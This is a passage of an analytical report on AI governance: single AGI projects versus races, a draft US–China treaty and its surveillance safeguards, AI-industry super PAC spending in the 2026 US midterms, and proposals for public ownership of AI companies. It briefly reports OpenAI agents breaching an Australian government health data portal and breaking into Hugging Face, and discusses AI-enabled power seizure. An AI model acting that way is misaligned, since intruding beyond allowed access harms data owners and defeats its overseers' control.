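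The contrary argument is that a race may produce a single winner anyway, and that rivals can constrain the leader only while they are close behind. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how, if AI progress accelerated very rapidly, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened next for the whole world. Other people would get power back only if the project chose to share it. Scher and colleagues likewise warn that one to ten people at a private company could control superintelligence, with little public oversight.

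Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, accepts that having many developers could make high safety standards harder to maintain.

Whether a single AI project would be safer than a race depends on how likely the race is to produce a runaway winner. Suppose that chance is 30%, and a runaway winner would have a 50% chance of using AI to seize power. The race would then carry a 15% risk of a power seizure. A single project would have no close rival from the start, so it would be safer in this respect only if its safeguards kept the risk below 15%. If the chance of a runaway winner were 80%, the limit would rise to 40%. Nobody knows the true numbers, but someone who expects developers to remain closely matched has much less reason to support merging them into one project.

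Forethought's argument does not apply equally to a worldwide project. No single president could command a laboratory that the United States, China and others ran jointly, and officials from each country would watch the others for misconduct. But a worldwide project would have no rival, whereas a Western one would still compete with China. If the worldwide project's members agreed to misuse it, or one of them took control, no outside developer could match its systems.

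A treaty that stopped all developers would avoid this problem for as long as it held, because nobody would own a superior model. Scher and colleagues make this argument in response to the charge that their plan enables authoritarian rule. They accept that officials could misuse the plan's monitoring powers, but think the present course is much more dangerous. Their comparison depends on someone building a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owners, and they also think developers are not on track to build one. Their warning about dictatorship is therefore weaker than their warning about loss of control.

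### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer and would have little say under the proposals that grant the strongest powers. MIRI's Executive Council could invite other countries to join its discussions or become members, but at first only the United States and China could vote. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²² operations, about two weeks' work for 16 H100 chips, would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and the Brazilian government could not overrule either of them.

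Countries that stayed out of the treaty would also be at a disadvantage, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips and could limit their remote use of chips. Scher and colleagues see continued access to chips as an incentive to join, but a country that cannot make its own would have little choice. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty that China led. It might accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

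These countries could still be better off with a treaty. They now have no vote on what American and Chinese companies build, and a state that overtook all the others could ignore them. MIRI defends the small Council as more flexible because fewer countries would have to agree on changes. That is a good reason to keep urgent technical decisions in a small group, but a weaker reason to let two countries decide when everyone else's restrictions end.

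The US–China incident channel also leaves out other countries, even those that report the kind of incident it is for. VOA reports that Australia, for example, said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The UN dialogue includes every country but can't order a company to do anything.

### Vetoes, surveillance and proposed safeguards

Vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, and neither would be likely to join a treaty without one, but vetoes could also weaken enforcement. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, visits to sites where a country suspects cheating. Because the Council acts by consensus, either member could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each country gather intelligence on the other independently.

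A deadlock could also leave the rules out of date. If researchers found a much more efficient training method, the head of the technical body could lower the computation limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This stops one official from tightening the rules permanently, but it also lets either country restore a limit that has become too loose.

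Monitoring would reach well beyond the few companies that train frontier models. Governments would keep registers of chips, examine training data and track the employment of people who had worked in restricted research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so most people would not face this monitoring. But an official could use the same records to follow a critic of the government or learn a rival company's secrets. In 2023, OpenAI argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, partly because doing so would require "something like a global surveillance regime".

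The draft includes some protection against misuse. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and the technical body would have to log access to sensitive data. A researcher's own government could supervise interviews. The head of the technical body would serve a four-year term, renewable once, but the Council could dismiss them sooner. Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow legal powers and greater transparency wherever a government gains new authority at home, but they do not specify what the government would have to publish.

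Most of the information would go to governments instead of the public. The technical body would share details of declared training with the United States and China, and reports on researchers would go to the Council. Some secrecy is necessary, since a public list of data centres and their security would help thieves and saboteurs. The treaty could still require the technical body to publish how many projects it had approved, refused or exempted in each country, so outsiders could see whether its two leading members were favouring their own companies.

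For a single AI project, Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The project would have to be open about its capabilities and risks, and rules could stop it from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media, so that it could not turn a technical lead into political influence. Forethought considers these limits less reliable than real competition, because a company that ignores its rivals loses customers, while a project that becomes powerful enough may be able to ignore its rules.

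None of the three designs has a fixed end date for the new authority. MIRI's treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and one possible condition for lifting its restrictions is a record of several years of success in solving alignment problems. A fixed end date would prevent two governments from keeping emergency powers indefinitely, but, as with a pause, it might come too early, and it could encourage countries to prepare for a race the day after. Regular votes on whether to continue the authority, with countries outside the Council taking part, would address some of the concern about permanent control without ending every restriction on a set date.

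## Industry money and public-ownership proposals in the 2026 US elections

No international limit on AI will work without the US government, and Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. Concern about AI was widespread, but polls in early summer had put it near the bottom of voters' priorities, so the midterms tested whether that concern would put any pressure on politicians. Two political networks with money from the AI industry tried to influence the outcome, one to limit regulation and the other to strengthen it.

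### How a super PAC works

A super PAC (political action committee) can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. The Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision made this possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code generally don't have to. If a company gives to one of these nonprofits and the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public sees only the nonprofit's name, and journalists call the money dark money.

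Super PAC advertisements often have nothing to do with the donors' cause. The Los Angeles Times describes ads funded by the AI industry that quoted President Trump's praise for a Republican in Utah and applauded a Democrat in Oregon for standing up to drug companies. Voters who disliked AI money would have had trouble recognising that it paid for these ads.

### Who paid for the two networks

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. It funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October 2026, a third super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favour data centres.

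Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows the group took in $50.3 million in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. In the first quarter of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave another $25 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

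Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future had raised by the end of March. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, though OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

The network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on official filings, counts only $80.8 million for the network's super PACs. Much of the difference, about $59 million, may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Some may also have been pledges that donors never paid.

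The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and opposes blocking state laws. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, run it. Its nonprofit raised $80 million, half from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors, although the network campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

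Anthropic required that its money not go to elections, according to a HR NEWS (2026) summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Even so, if the nonprofit pays for research and lobbying with Anthropic's $40 million, it can spend more of the other donors' $40 million on campaigns.

Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the Public First super PAC. Amodei contributed $1 million, and he and five colleagues together gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million it had raised by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The tracker also mentions critics who think Anthropic favours policies that would help its business.

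Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, in June 2026 with support from technology workers, and it had nearly $400,000 at the end of that month, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It campaigns for workers' rights and AI safety rules, and against what it considers attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
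|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to add their own |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic (about $40 million) |
| Reported spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Official filings show lower totals for ads supporting or opposing candidates for Congress. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million for Leading the Future's network. On the other side, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $18.5 million for Public First's Democratic arm, and its *Defending Our Values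 PAC* (2026) lists $7.9 million for the Republican arm. NDTV Profit's higher totals probably include state races, general advertising about AI and running costs.

Elon Musk, who leads xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two networks combined. About $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026). Musk also has interests in cars, rockets and social media, so his donations are better evidence of how much one technology owner can spend on political influence than of what the AI industry wanted.

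### What the money achieved

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because most of its candidates were likely to win anyway. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It can expect about 41 of the 48 to win (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4) even if its money changes nothing. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which summarises a report by WIRED.

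The most the network spent to support a candidate was $5.2 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

Its best-known success came in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

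AI money may not have decided that race, since the losing side had more of it. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that Lasher was always the favourite. The retiring congressman and the governor endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed his campaign with at least $10 million. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by making him better known. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies".

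Spending heavily against one politician can influence others. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future is modelled, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and other candidates could see that opposing the industry might lose them their own races. But the deterrent is weaker if the target recovers, and Brown won a Senate seat in 2026 after campaigning on unease about data centres.

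The attack on Bores also cost the network donations. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

Both networks then largely stayed out of competitive general-election races. The Intercept found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash across its network. A CNBC count that includes more groups, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, found that about three-quarters of the money AI groups had spent on federal candidates by 20 October went to primaries.

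The Intercept attributes the retreat to the industry discovering how unpopular AI and data centres were. Leading the Future says instead that primaries are a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports from TechCrunch. Both explanations are plausible. In a safe district, the primary effectively chooses the winner, and few people vote in it, so money goes further. But these advantages do not explain why the network spent so much on Graham in the final weeks, when her seat was suddenly at risk.

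Winning candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received over $1 million in support, called for federal guardrails.

Still, a lobby needs much less support to block a law than to pass one. In the Senate, 41 members can block most bills. Access to a few dozen lawmakers who would otherwise be undecided could therefore help Leading the Future more than its record in close races suggests.

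### Why Democrats won

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress and, for the first time in 20 years, won a majority of governorships, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation*. Several winners had attacked technology companies. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

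But voters had other reasons to turn against Republicans. Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*, a live report on the election, attributes the result to frustration with the economy and with Trump's war against Iran, which had sharply raised petrol prices. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said his party had won on affordability. He also thought voters had connected corruption with bad policy.

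Voter surveys support him. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked swing voters in September and October which issue mattered most to their choice. Corbett reports in *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory* (2026) that 41% said the economy, jobs and the cost of living, and that 76% of those gave inflation or living costs as the reason. Prices were therefore the main concern for about 31% of all swing voters (0.41 × 0.76). In Maine, Michigan and Texas, likely voters put government corruption second.

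Other results make AI look much more important. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. In exit polling, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. They might have said the same of prices, the war and corruption, so this figure does not show that AI changed their vote.

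The causes also overlap. A family angry about its electricity bill may blame a data centre, which makes AI part of its concern about affordability. Someone who thinks Musk bought influence over Trump might tell a pollster that corruption was the main issue. AI probably contributed to the result partly through these older complaints.

Party seems to have mattered more than AI policy in the races where the two networks competed. The most prominent losing candidates backed by Leading the Future were Republicans. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, while the Democrats Public First backed did better. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future had spent $310,000 in the primaries on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm had spent nearly $857,000 on his opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, although voters who mainly wanted to punish the AI industry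 would have had more reason to choose Singer.

Guardrails Action, an advocacy group for strong AI regulation, sponsored a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Around 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending to influence the midterms. *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic Than AIPAC* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI-backed super PACs.

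This is unusually direct evidence of concern about the industry's political power. But respondents learned from the question where the money came from, which viewers rarely learn from campaign ads. The sponsor also had an interest in showing candidates that AI money was dangerous to accept. Democrats won Senate races in all three states, but they also won in several states the poll did not cover, so the results cannot show whether respondents acted on their answers.

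Politicians may act as if AI decided the election even if it did not. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. The new House members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado. Committee control also lets Democrats investigate AI companies without facing a Trump veto. Senator Ed Markey has already promised to send technology executives many subpoenas, according to Miller and colleagues.

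### Proposals to change who owns AI

Several Democrats who attacked the industry's power also wanted to transfer its profits, or part of its ownership, to the public. The table lists what these proposals would transfer, along with two other ways to limit the power of AI companies' owners.

| Proposal | What would change hands | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% public stake (Abdul El-Sayed) | Half the shares in the largest AI companies | Whoever casts the public's votes |
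| Wealth fund (Bernie Sanders) | Money or assets placed in a public fund | The fund's managers, under rules from Congress |
| AI Horizon Fund (Mark Kelly) | Taxes on large companies | Congress and the officials who spend the money |
| Competition enforcement | Customers, contracts or parts of a company | Other private owners, under court supervision |
| Resolution against bailouts | Nothing, since investors would keep their losses | Congress, which could change its mind |

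El-Sayed, elected as a senator for Michigan, supports a 50% public stake in each of the largest AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks the public will bear* (2026). The public could get the shares in two basic ways. If a company is worth $1 trillion and has a billion shares, the government could buy half of them for $500 billion. Or a law could make the company issue another billion shares to the public for free, which would cut the value of each existing share from $1,000 to about $500. The owners would probably challenge the second method in court, because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property.

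The public's income would depend on profits, which may be small for years. If the company earned $40 billion a year and paid all of it out, the public's half would be about $59 a year for each of 340 million Americans. The stake would be worth much more if AI took over a large part of the economy, the situation that worries people who expect workers to lose their income.

A law would also have to specify who votes the shares. With exactly half the votes, the government could block decisions but not impose its own. Shares without votes would give the public money but no control. If the president's appointees cast the votes, the executive branch would have influence within each company over its models, staff and military contracts. The Department of War threatened Anthropic when the company refused its terms, which a government with half the board seats might not have needed to do.

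A wealth fund invests money for the public and spends some of the returns. Kelly's fund would help workers move to new jobs, and Sanders proposed a wealth fund for similar purposes. Norway's oil fund avoids controlling companies by investing only abroad and keeping its stake in each company small. An American fund that held a few percent of many businesses would likewise share in the gains from AI without running the developers.

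Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a state-owned oil fund. Public ownership did not protect the payments in 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of the money for them.

Senator Kelly of Arizona would finance the AI Horizon Fund by taxing large companies' excess profits, their digital advertising and the use of AI. The companies' owners would keep their shares and all their voting rights. Bores had made a similar proposal in April, to tax AI use and equity in frontier developers and pay people directly with the revenue.

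The choice of tax matters for concentration. An excess-profits tax falls on earnings above a normal return. If a company with $100 billion in assets made $40 billion in profit, and the law treated a 10% return as normal, the tax would apply to $30 billion. A company facing close competition would owe little or nothing. By contrast, a tax on AI use would fall partly on a corner shop that used a chatbot for its accounts, because developers would pass on some of the cost.

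Taxing companies that replace workers is popular. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* describes a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters in which at least 80% wanted government retraining programmes, and large majorities wanted companies that replaced workers with AI to help pay for them. Working Families Power, a progressive organising group, sponsored the poll, which did not test whether people would accept higher prices for AI.

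**Competition enforcement.** Federal regulators can ask a court to stop a merger, end an exclusive contract or split up a company. None of these remedies gives the government shares in the company. In September 2025, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser.

Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage of the market and adding the results. If one company has 40% and four others have 15% each, the total is 40² + 4 × 15², or 2,500. Splitting the largest company in half would lower the total to 1,700, just under the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 federal merger guidelines. But each half would have to pay to train its own models, and one might soon fall behind.

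On 29 October, House progressives introduced a resolution declaring that taxpayers should not rescue AI companies if their share prices collapse. Nobody had formally proposed a rescue, and HR NEWS calls the resolution a warning. It is meant to stop owners from keeping their profits while passing their losses to the public. A later Congress could ignore it during a financial crisis, especially if the government relied on the companies' models by then.

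The resolution also conflicts with a large public stake. If taxpayers owned half of an AI company, its collapse would cost them half of its value, which would make it harder to let the company fail. The US government took a majority of General Motors' shares when it rescued the company in 2009, and recovered about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it invested.

### Ownership compared with precaution

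These proposals would change who gains from AI without necessarily making it safer. OpenAI's agents could still have broken into Hugging Face if the public had owned half of OpenAI. Conversely, a licensing authority could block a dangerous model while private shareholders kept the profits from the models it approved. Competition enforcement might increase the danger by adding companies to the race.

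A public stake could also weaken safety regulation, because every month that a regulator delayed a profitable model would cost the Treasury far more than it does now. The government already receives a share of companies' profits through taxes, but that share is often small. The Business Times cites an estimate from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid federal income tax equal to 4.9% of their US profits in 2025. At that rate, owning half of a company would raise the government's share of its profits to about 52% (4.9% plus half of the remaining 95.1%).

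Officials might also favour the companies they owned over smaller competitors in government contracts or antitrust cases. Policies on the right can create the same problem as the left's proposals. The Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which gave it a financial reason to prefer Intel to other American chipmakers. A 50% stake in frontier developers would go much further and create the close partnership between a president and AI companies that nonplus considers one of the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

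Supporters reply that private owners have an even stronger financial reason to release a model early, and that voters cannot remove them. They add that a public shareholder could accept lower profits in exchange for more testing, which other investors might resist. El-Sayed also wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate frontier models before release. In a Business Times opinion piece, a former UNESCO official similarly calls for independent, well-funded institutions to oversee AI.

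Separating the owner from the regulator would answer much of the objection, but only if the two stayed separate under pressure. An independent trust could hold the shares, with trustees who had to publish how they voted and whom the president could not dismiss at will. The regulator would need a budget that did not depend on dividends from the companies it examined. A wealth fund with small stakes in many businesses would have less reason than a half-owner to protect any one developer, but also less say over what that developer did.

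Supporters can also argue that redistribution protects democracy by leaving billionaires with less money to spend on elections. Common Dreams' *From Maine to Michigan to Texas, 'Rise of Real Economic Populism' Trounces Right-Wing Billionaire Cash* (2026) quotes Texas's new Democratic senator, James Talarico, who wants to get big money out of politics so that "no billionaire or trillionaire can buy our elections". But redistribution would have to be enormous to limit their spending. If Musk is worth $1 trillion, the $445 million he spent was less than 0.05% of his wealth, equivalent to about $89 for a household with $200,000. He could lose half his fortune and still spend as much at the next election. Limits on donations to super PACs would address election spending more directly, but they would probably require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment.
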